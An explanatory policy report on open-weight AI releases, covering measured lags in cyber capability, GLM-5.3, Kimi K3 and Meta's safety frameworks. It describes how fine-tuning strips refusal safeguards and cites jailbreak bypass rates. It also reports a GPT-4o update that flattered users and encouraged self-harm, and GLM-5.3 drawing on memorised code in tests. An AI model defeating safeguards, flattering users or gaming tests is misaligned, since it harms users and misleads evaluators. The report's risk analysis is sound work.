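# Will developers of open-weight AI models withhold them once they become dangerous?

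## What is an open-weight release, and why does its timing matter?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and they determine how it responds to a request. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and pass it on. Many Chinese laboratories started out by building on Llama, the open-weight family of the American company Meta, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies have since become leading publishers of open-weight models. OpenAI, which keeps its strongest models closed, published an open-weight series called gpt-oss in August 2025.

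A closed model's weights stay on its developer's servers, and people use the model through a chat page or an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests. Some developers host their models this way and also publish the weights. Z.ai, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University and is also known as Zhipu AI, does both with its GLM models, so other firms can host them for their own customers.

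People often call such models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. Most of these releases leave out the training data and training code, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Without the data and code, an outsider can use and modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or fully check how it was made. That matters a good deal to scientists but much less for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and retrain the model.

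### What the developer can still control

A company that hosts a model can filter out dangerous requests and answers, monitor for patterns of abuse, and check who its customers are and ban them. All of this depends on requests passing through the company's servers. A developer can publish a filter together with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that a person running a private copy can trivially switch it off.

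The remaining safeguards are those the developer trained into the weights, chiefly the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples, can remove them. Casper and colleagues found that standard methods of safety training and of making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge fail within dozens of fine-tuning steps, each of which is one small adjustment of the weights. The best tamper-resistant methods had lasted several hundred steps when outside teams attacked them. An attacker might overcome even resistance to thousands of steps with only minutes of work and tens of dollars. The attacker also doesn't need a collection of harmful examples, since Tse and colleagues observe that the model will write them if prompted.

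The size of the largest open-weight models offers some protection, because running and retraining them takes expensive hardware and expertise that most casual misusers lack. But one competent team can alter a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests and post the result for everyone else, and thousands of text models altered this way already exist.

Safeguards on closed models can be bypassed too. The safety nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many topics, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But a company can patch a hosted model for every user the same day, whereas a fix to an open-weight model reaches only those who choose to install it.

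A developer also cannot take back an open-weight release. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update had made the hosted model GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, because deleting the official page would leave every existing copy working.

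A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but it cannot undo a release. While it waits, though, researchers cannot take the model apart to study it, and hospitals or firms that must keep data on their own machines cannot use it.

### The lag, and what defenders do with it

The lag is the time between a closed model first showing a capability and an open-weight model matching it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls this "preparation time" and estimates it at four to seven months for hacking skills in mid-2026. Suppose a closed model becomes good at finding flaws in software. Software makers with access to it can search their own code, write patches and get users to install them. Attackers may want the same help, but they have to use a service that filters requests and can ban them. Once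 an equally able open-weight model appears, they can run it unobserved. The useful part of the lag is shorter than the whole, because defenders can start only when they get access to the closed model. In that time they have to find flaws and also get patches installed, which is slow.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave trusted defenders access under a programme called Project Glasswing, rather than putting the model on general sale. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

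In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai's own figures gave it a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of newer closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. At first only selected security partners could use it. Z.ai then released the weights, and by 29 September Fasano and colleagues had reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

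So a skill that Anthropic had restricted to chosen defenders was available to download about five months later. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. It is doubtful that GLM-5.3 had fully caught up with Mythos Preview. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combines several cyber tests into one index, on which GLM-5.3 scores at the level closed models had reached before Mythos Preview appeared. The length of the lag depends on which test is used to compare the models.

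### Five choices

A developer can choose from a spectrum of access to a finished model, ranging from use inside the company to the release of weights, data and code together, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes. Five positions on the spectrum matter here.

A developer can publish the full weights at once, but careful developers test the model first. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab tested its model Inkling. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the model to see the worst it could do. It published the weights after concluding that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

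A developer can delay releasing the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Z.ai gave access to vetted partners first, then opened wider access and the API, and then released the weights. A delay lengthens the lag by at most its own length, though a few weeks may be worth having if defenders use them. Z.ai had made GLM-5.3 purely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so the delay did not keep the starting point from anyone with similar skill, data and computing power.

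A third option is to publish a weakened version, either a smaller model or one whose training data was filtered to remove hazardous material. Tse and colleagues rate filtering among the most durable defences known, because fine-tuning can remove a refusal much more easily than it can restore knowledge the model never learned. Filtering has worked best for biological hazards, but even there it is unreliable. One attempt at filtering for gpt-oss proved ineffective, and a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper to consult. Filtering looks even harder for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

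The fourth option is to offer only a hosted service. The developer keeps its filters and its power to ban users or withdraw the model, and most customers still get most of what they want. The developer can also choose its customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

Last, the developer can keep the model internal. Outsiders then cannot misuse it or benefit from it, and they cannot check the developer's claims about it unless the developer gives them access.

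Here, "withholding" a model means not publishing its weights, whether or not the developer sells access to it. A delayed release is temporary withholding. Until the weights are published, outsiders can tell a delayed model from a permanently withheld one only by what the developer has promised, and a promise that names a date or a condition is better evidence than an intention to publish "later".

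Tse and colleagues tie release choices like these to levels of risk. They recommend full release when the risk is broadly acceptable even after tampering, staged or restricted access when it is tolerable only with extra measures, and suspension when the model crosses a red line. They also argue that a capability should count as dangerous at a lower level if the weights will be public. Z.ai put its name to the framework, which is of some interest because the company is a leading publisher of open weights. But the framework only makes recommendations, and how Z.ai handles its next dangerous model will be better evidence of the company's practice.

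### Safety or profit?

Outsiders can't tell whether a company is withholding a model because it is dangerous or because it earns money, but the motive affects what the company does later. A company worried about misuse should withhold more as its models become more dangerous, while one protecting its revenue will publish a dangerous model once that becomes more profitable.

A developer's stated reason for withholding a model is weak evidence of its actual motive. Any developer can cite safety, and calling a model too dangerous to publish also makes it sound very capable. Critics commonly suspect that safety claims serve commercial interests. In July 2026, for example, some accused Anthropic of wanting open-weight models banned to protect its business. Its chief executive replied in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had never advocated a ban, and called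 open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. A stated reason is stronger evidence when outsiders can check it, for instance when the developer names the dangerous capability, publishes the test result and says what would have to change before it released the weights.

A developer that sells access to its model to anyone has a commercial motive to keep the weights private, because this stops other hosts from undercutting it. But a developer worried only about misuse might do the same, because it can filter requests and ban users on its own service. A developer's motive is clearer when it gives up sales. Anthropic turned away paying customers when it limited Mythos Preview to defenders, which is harder to explain by short-term profit than an ordinary closed launch.

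A developer's response to a rival's release can also indicate why it had been withholding its own weights. Baidu had followed a closed strategy but began publishing the weights of some flagship models as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open models were spreading. Competition is the most likely explanation, and a company that publishes for that reason was probably not withholding for safety reasons. However, if the rival's model is just as dangerous, a safety-minded developer may also publish because it decides that withholding no longer protects anyone. A developer that publishes in response to a popular but clearly less dangerous model shows that it was weighing commercial interests rather than safety, because the rival's release changed the commercial calculation but not the hazard.

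### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that the lag will lengthen by itself as hazards grow. On this view, open-weight developers publish today because their models are not yet very dangerous. As the models improve, each developer will reach a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it will withhold a model because of its policy or on moral grounds. Closed models will keep improving while downloadable ones stall or arrive later, and defenders will gain time without new legislation.

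For this to happen, developers must test for the hazard and act on what they find. Enough of them must do so, because the lag for any capability ends when the first developer publishes a model that has it. It would be strong evidence if a developer withheld a planned release because of a test result and kept to that decision while customers left for less dangerous open models. The evidence would be stronger if several developers did this, especially if the lag then grew as the hazards increased. If developers began publishing weakened versions of their models, the lag should grow most in fields such as hacking and biology.

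The hypothesis would be less plausible if developers kept releasing models with abilities that closed companies had judged too dangerous for general access, if safety delays ended on schedule regardless of test results, or if the lag held steady or shrank while hazards rose. GLM-5.3 provides some evidence for each side, because Z.ai delayed the weights, citing safety, but then published a model whose safeguards testers easily bypassed.

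A longer lag would not be enough to confirm the idea, because it could have causes other than open-weight developers' own restraint. They could fall behind because they lack chips or money, or a government could forbid publication. A closed company can also change the measured lag by holding back a finished model, because outsiders usually date a capability from its announcement.

Continued publication is ambiguous too, since a developer that publishes everything today may sincerely intend to stop at a threshold it has not reached. Its testing gives some indication of whether it does. A developer that never fine-tunes its own model to be harmful before release has little means of knowing how dangerous the model will be once others can download and modify it. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running this test. Thinking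 Machines Lab also ran it for Inkling.

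## How far behind closed models are open-weight models, and is the gap growing?

Most recent estimates place the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. The lag in hacking ability shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. The lag in general capabilities may have grown by a month, though a change that small could easily result from the estimation method. Neither result fits the hypothesis that the lag lengthens by itself as models become more dangerous, but lags are harder to measure than these figures make it appear.

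### How to measure a lag

An open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and the release of the earliest closed model that did at least as well on the same test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) measures this lag with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard benchmarks into one score. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a level OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The strongest closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60, but that doesn't affect the lag, which measures how old an open-weight model's abilities are and not how much better the best closed models have since become.

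The lag also depends on when it is measured. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 (March 2026), 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview (both April). Closed models had passed GLM-5.3's level four or five months before Z.ai launched it in August. It was still the best open-weight model on the index in mid-October, six to seven months after closed models had reached its level, which is the lag that Barry reported.

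The lag is shortest when measured on the day an open-weight model launches, because it then grows every day until someone publishes a better one. For defenders, launch day is usually the right day to use, since that is when attackers get the new ability. Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months and the UK AI Security Institute's figure of four to seven come from different ways of counting, so the difference between them is not evidence that the gap is growing.

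### The UK tests of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured the gap from release dates. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, each possibly the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

The first part of the study used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws, cryptography, and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Eighteen were within reach of someone with a technical background but little security experience, while eight needed an expert with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro was comparable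 to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The closest matches were the same when the institute used all 96 of its tasks and allowed far more tokens.

For the second part the institute used a cyber range, a simulated network that a model must attack from start to finish without help. The range, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and the 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept up with the newer Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. The institute's headline figure of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 but understates the lag of V4-Pro, which was at least seven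 months on the long attack and probably more.

The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It chose the 70 tasks to compare results over time, so the fairest comparison is probably between that earlier lag and the four or five months on the short tasks, which would be a large drop. But the 2025 tests were internal, and outsiders cannot check them.

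An evaluation by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) offers some support. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a new open-weight model from Moonshot AI that was then the most capable Chinese model. It scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, while Claude Opus 4, a closed model released more than five months before it, scored 66.7%.

The open-weight models in the UK study were also cheaper. A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures are based on the developers' list prices, but the institute ran the open-weight models with other hosts, so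 the real costs may differ. Even so, someone could run V4-Pro dozens of times for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, which makes up for some unreliability.

UK AISI treats the range as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges than tasks. When a model stalls on a range, the institute can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-run company. The institute also warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

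### Why Kimi K3 looked so far behind

In mid-July, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together before that date. The findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) look much less favourable to open-weight models.

One of the tests, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack in stages: crashing the program, gaining control of its memory, redirecting it, and finally making it run any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The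 best models reached the last stage, which gives an attacker control of the target, on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 reached it on none.

On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done this, and the two most reliable succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to over 40%, but the institutes concluded from it that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given access.

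The assessment was preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and they based their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench alone.

The two sets of results are compatible because the first measures the gap in time and the second measures it in ability. Suppose closed models gain one point a month on a test and open-weight models follow five months behind, so the gap in score is five points. In April, closed models gain an extra seven points. In July, the best open-weight model still matches the best closed model from February, so the lag is still five months, but the gap in score has grown to twelve points.

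A jump like this lengthens the lag only later. Once open-weight models reach the level that closed models had just before April, they have seven extra points to gain. If they kept gaining one point a month, the lag would rise to twelve months by the time they had gained all seven. It would stay short only if open-weight models also jumped.

Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber scores since early 2025, and that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Whether open-weight models are falling further behind in hacking therefore depends largely on how soon one of them matches those two models.

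### Has an open-weight model matched the April jump?

Kimi K3 had not, as its ExploitBench results show. GLM-5.3, launched a month later, came close.

GLM-5.3 scores two points below GPT-5.5 and five below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores on the index rest on only a few tests, so the two-point difference may mean little. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* that Anthropic's researchers put GLM-5.3 near Mythos Preview at building exploits.

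An experiment on real software gives a better idea of what GLM-5.3 can do. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, it publishes the corrected code some time before users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used these fixes to identify the underlying flaws and build attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer and steal saved passwords. This shows that an open-weight model can now build complete attacks on a major browser. It does not put GLM-5.3 level with Mythos Preview, because starting from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw.

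The security company Irregular got less dramatic results on CyScenarioBench, its test of long attacks with many dependent stages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. But closed models began solving such scenarios before the April jump, starting with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, roughly seven months after GPT-5.2. Kimi K3 solved nothing on Irregular's hardest suite, which asks for original research into flaws in real systems.

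GLM-5.3 seems to have covered most of the April jump in about four months, much less time than it would have taken at open-weight models' earlier pace, which counts against the hypothesis. No open-weight model in these tests had covered the rest of the jump by October, so the lag behind Mythos Preview's full ability had already reached six months and was continuing. The tests did not include Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 or Meta's Muse Spark Open, any of which may have gone further.

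### The lag in general ability

Epoch AI also estimates the lag in overall AI capabilities, using an index that combines many benchmarks. It found that the best open-weight models were four months behind on average between January and late May 2026. The difference in score was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

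To calculate these averages, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available on each day and finds the most recent leading closed model that was not clearly better. Because index scores are uncertain, it redraws the benchmark results at random many times and recalculates the index each time. If the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the redraws, Epoch AI counts it as having caught up. This rule is lenient, and the four-month average would rise to six months if the open-weight model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's.

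The choice of rule therefore changes the estimated gap by twice as much as the apparent growth from three months to four. The two periods also differ in length, since one covers almost three years and the other five months. Epoch AI itself calls the new gap only slightly larger.

| Skills tested | Open-weight models | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, internal tests | Released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months | UK AI Security Institute |
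| Hacking, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months | UK AI Security Institute |
| Hacking, 32-step attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | UK AI Security Institute |
| Hacking, combined index | GLM-5.3, counted from October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| General ability | Best on each day, January 2023–October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | Best on each day, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 with strict matching | Epoch AI |

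The general estimate is also getting old. In the data behind it, the highest-scoring OpenAI model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November. Open-weight models have also improved since May, and we can't tell from the four-month figure which side has improved faster.

### What the measures miss

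A model may be capable of much more than it shows in a test. Drawing out more of its ability, through better prompts, tools or further training, is called elicitation. UK AISI made no special effort at this and thinks its setup slightly underestimates open-weight models, but the underestimate may be larger. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 by fine-tuning alone, and Japan's AI Safety Institute rated the new model's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Few attackers have Z.ai's resources, but some governments do.

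Benchmark tuning has the opposite effect, making open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are. A developer can train a model for the kinds of question that appear in well-known public tests, which raises its scores faster than its general ability. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, and considers tuning a plausible reason. In *Import AI 465*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, a competitor, suspected tuning in Kimi K3, which scored well but was somewhat brittle elsewhere. The government institutes' own tasks should be harder to train for than public ones, which is a good reason to give their results more weight.

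Even without deliberate tuning, a model may have seen the answers to a test. The company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec reports that in about 80% of the successful runs the company examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. Closed models do this too, so it is unclear how much it distorts their comparison with open-weight models.

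The measured gap also depends on the age of the test. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against judging all models, past and present, by one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits only the models of its time. Open and closed models may both score near the maximum on an old test, which makes the gap seem to vanish. Early models all score so low on a very new test that their order is mostly noise.

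Lags also vary widely between skills. Kimi K2 Thinking was more than five months behind on CVE-Bench, but it beat GPT-5 on one of CAISI's two mathematics tests only three months after GPT-5's release. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. None of these estimates covers biological weapons, where a long delay might matter most.

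The Decoder suggests one reason why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than its general scores would suggest. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning that it trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little about how to build exploits. If this explanation is right, filters on closed models slow down imitators as well as criminals. The explanation remains a conjecture, and GLM-5.3 shows how quickly a developer can improve a model's hacking when it tries to.

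The British and American institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure everything the models could do, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. An attacker who can't get round the safeguards may find Kimi K3, which scored 32% on ExploitBench, more useful than a closed model that could score 76% but refuses to help. Such an attacker would gain a new ability even though the open-weight model is still far behind.

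Epoch AI points out that its estimate of the lag may be too short because leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons. If closed-model companies withhold more of their best models as the hazards grow, the measured lag will shrink or hold steady even as open-weight models fall further behind those companies' best models.

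## What has Meta promised, and which models has it kept closed?

Meta used to publish the weights of its leading Llama models, but in April 2026 it kept their successor, Muse Spark, closed, as the hypothesis predicts. Its AI chief later cited biological hazards as a reason. In October, Meta published the weights of a newer version of Muse Spark, days after unveiling a stronger model that it kept closed. Because Meta has a written policy on dangerous models and publishes many of its test results, outsiders can partly check how well safety explains these decisions.

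### The 2024 case for openness

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that overtook closed rivals as more developers worked on it. He acknowledged that releasing weights also served Meta's interests. The company did not want to depend on a competitor's platform, and giving weights away cost it little because its business was not selling access to models. On safety, he argued that outsiders could inspect open models, and that large institutions with plenty of computing power could use them to keep small-scale misusers in check.

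The point about revenue held only while Meta was not selling models. By 2026 it was pursuing paid AI products, so it had more to lose by giving away its best models.

### The 2025 framework

In May 2024, Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies. In February 2025, it published its *Frontier AI Framework*, which set out when it would refuse to release a model (Meta, 2025). Meta listed the disasters it wanted to prevent, which it called "outcomes", and for each one described one or more threat scenarios, or ways someone might use a model to cause it. Meta said it would test whether a model had the skills a scenario required.

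Three of the outcomes concern cybersecurity:

- An AI system breaks into a large company's network from start to finish without human help, even though the company has installed every patch and follows best practice.
- An AI system finds and exploits serious unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them. The scenario involves flaws that would take a team of experts at least a month to find.
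- Automated scams cause widespread economic damage. The AI runs the whole fraud, including the slow work of winning a victim's trust.

The other three concern chemical and biological weapons:

- Small groups with low or moderate skill gain the ability to make known weapons of medium impact.
- A skilled and well-resourced group obtains a high-impact biological weapon comparable to known ones.
- A skilled group develops a high-impact biological weapon with new capabilities.

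These definitions are demanding, especially for hacking. Kimi K3's one complete attack on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network would fall far short of the first outcome, because that network had no defenders. A commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, considered the cyber thresholds very high and the listed safeguards unpromising. Meta's examples of safeguards were fine-tuning, filters against misuse, blocking by country or sanctions list, and staged release. Only fine-tuning stays with a model after someone downloads it, and that person can undo it.

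Meta sorted models into three risk levels. A "moderate" model would not significantly help anyone carry out a threat scenario, and Meta could release it. A "high" model would help significantly, but not enough to make a scenario possible. Meta would not release such a model, and would limit access to a core research team, until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. A "critical" model would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario, with no way to mitigate the risk. Meta would stop developing it and let only a few experts use it.

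The word "uniquely" weakens the promise a good deal. Meta defined it to mean that the scenario would not occur without the model. Suppose Meta trains a model that can guide a small group through making a weapon, but a Chinese open-weight model can already do so. The group could go ahead without Meta's model, so Meta's model does not uniquely enable the attack. The "high" level has a similar weakness. Meta's uplift studies compare people who have the new model with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models, so a new model provides less uplift when the existing models are better.

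This approach measures marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already create. A good argument for it is that withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is free to download. But a company that follows it will be only as cautious as its least cautious capable competitor. Its thresholds become harder to cross as other developers publish dangerous models, so it could keep releasing more dangerous models without breaking its policy.

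The framework also left a lot to Meta's judgement. Meta thought the science of evaluation was too immature for fixed numerical limits on uplift, so senior managers would make the final assessment. If a model appeared critical, Meta would look for other obstacles to the catastrophe. If it found some, it could add them to the framework as new scenarios and move the model down to "high". This is reasonable if the obstacles are real, but Meta would be deciding whether they were while also wanting to use the model.

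### What changed in April 2026

Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark. The new framework has the same three levels but different tests and instructions.

| Level | Test in 2025 | Action in 2025 | Test in 2026 | Action in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant uplift towards a scenario | Release | Could not substantially contribute to any scenario | Deploy |
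| High | Significant uplift, but not enough to enable a scenario | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development | Development itself could substantially contribute, or deployment would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Continue development only if the risk is acceptable; deploy only if safeguards reduce it to moderate or lower |

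Meta dropped the instructions "Stop" and "Do not release", but this changes less in practice than it appears to. Under the 2025 rules, Meta could already release a "high" model once safeguards had reduced the risk, and could resume work on a "critical" one once it had adequate protection. The main change is that Meta now clearly rates a model before adding safeguards and then separately assesses the remaining risk, so a "high" rating no longer means that Meta will withhold the model from the public.

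The tests became stricter. A model "substantially contributes" to a scenario if it is a material factor in it, which is a much lower bar than being indispensable. The first cyber outcome now covers attacks on organisations with typical security as well as those that follow best practice. Meta also changed what it compares a model with. An outcome is now in scope if nobody could achieve it with existing tools *and without general-purpose AI*, and the cyber scenarios use the cost and time of an attack without frontier AI as their baseline. A competitor's dangerous model should therefore no longer make Meta's model look safe. The change is incomplete, because the definition of "critical" still uses "uniquely enable" and Meta's uplift studies still give the comparison group existing AI models.

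The new version is also much more specific about open weights. Meta assumes that an attacker can retrain an open-weight model, but can only send requests and try jailbreaks on a hosted one, so the same model can be acceptable as a service but not as a download. Meta promises that before publishing weights, it will train the model further in the dangerous field to find the most an attacker could get out of it. It may also test a version trained never to refuse. Moving a model from closed to open access requires an updated safety report.

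Meta begins its cybersecurity testing with simple hacking puzzles, each with a single target and few defences. A model's score is its chance of solving a puzzle at least once in ten attempts. A model that scores below 75% in every category is rated "moderate or lower". One that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally rated "high", and Meta will not deploy it before running harder tests. The rating would be confirmed if, for example, the model carried out a complete attack on a corporate-scale network without setting off its alarms, or wrote working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software. For an open-weight release, Meta must also run these tests on fine-tuned versions.

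The biological rules are harder to apply to a model that people can download. A model rated "high" needs strong evidence that its safeguards withstand attack. For example, Meta requires safe responses to at least 80% of the questions in BioTIER, a test of refusals on biological weapons, and to at least 40% when the questioner uses typical adversarial tricks. Those thresholds could make sense for a service that also monitors its users and bans some of them, but they are of little use for a downloaded model, whose refusals are easy to remove. Since Meta has promised to consider attackers who fine-tune, it should hardly ever be able to publish the weights of a model that it rates "high" for biology, although the policy never explicitly forbids this.

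In the 2025 version, Meta stated that it intended to keep releasing models openly. In the corresponding passage of the new version, it only lists model weights among the things it is beneficial to share, where its own processes allow. Meta also specifies in the new version that the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to the Chief AI Officer, approve deployments. The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also runs the laboratory that builds the models.

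### Why did Meta keep Muse Spark closed?

Zuckerberg had signalled a change about eight months earlier in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025. He wrote that the benefits of superintelligence should be shared as broadly as possible, but that it would raise new safety concerns and Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The letter named no model and gave no threshold for withholding one, so almost any later decision would have been consistent with it.

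SiliconANGLE's *Meta developing open-source versions of upcoming AI models* (2026) recounts that by December 2025 unnamed sources had told Bloomberg that Meta planned to keep its future language models closed. On 6 April 2026, Axios reported that Meta would also offer open versions of its next models. Two days later, Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. Capital Brief's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, first model from Zuckerberg's superintelligence team* reports that the model launched in Meta's own chatbot, with a private API preview for selected partners, and that Meta said it might open-source future versions.

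Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published on 28 April, rates the model "high" for chemical and biological risks before safeguards. Meta designs its tests to rule danger out, and Muse Spark did too well on scientific knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting and more directly weapons-related tasks for Meta to do so. The rating doesn't mean that Meta had shown Muse Spark could help someone build a weapon. Meta put the remaining risk at "moderate or lower" with safeguards, which included refusals, measures against persistent misusers and long-term monitoring for suspicious patterns of use. Of these, only the refusals could have accompanied the weights. The final rating therefore doesn't show whether an open version would have been acceptable, and the rating before safeguards suggests that it would not.

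In May, Wang told Bloomberg that Meta had kept Muse Spark proprietary because early training had indicated elevated risks, including biological hazards, according to Particle.news' *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*. Wang also considered the old open-source approach unsuitable for Meta's most advanced models in general.

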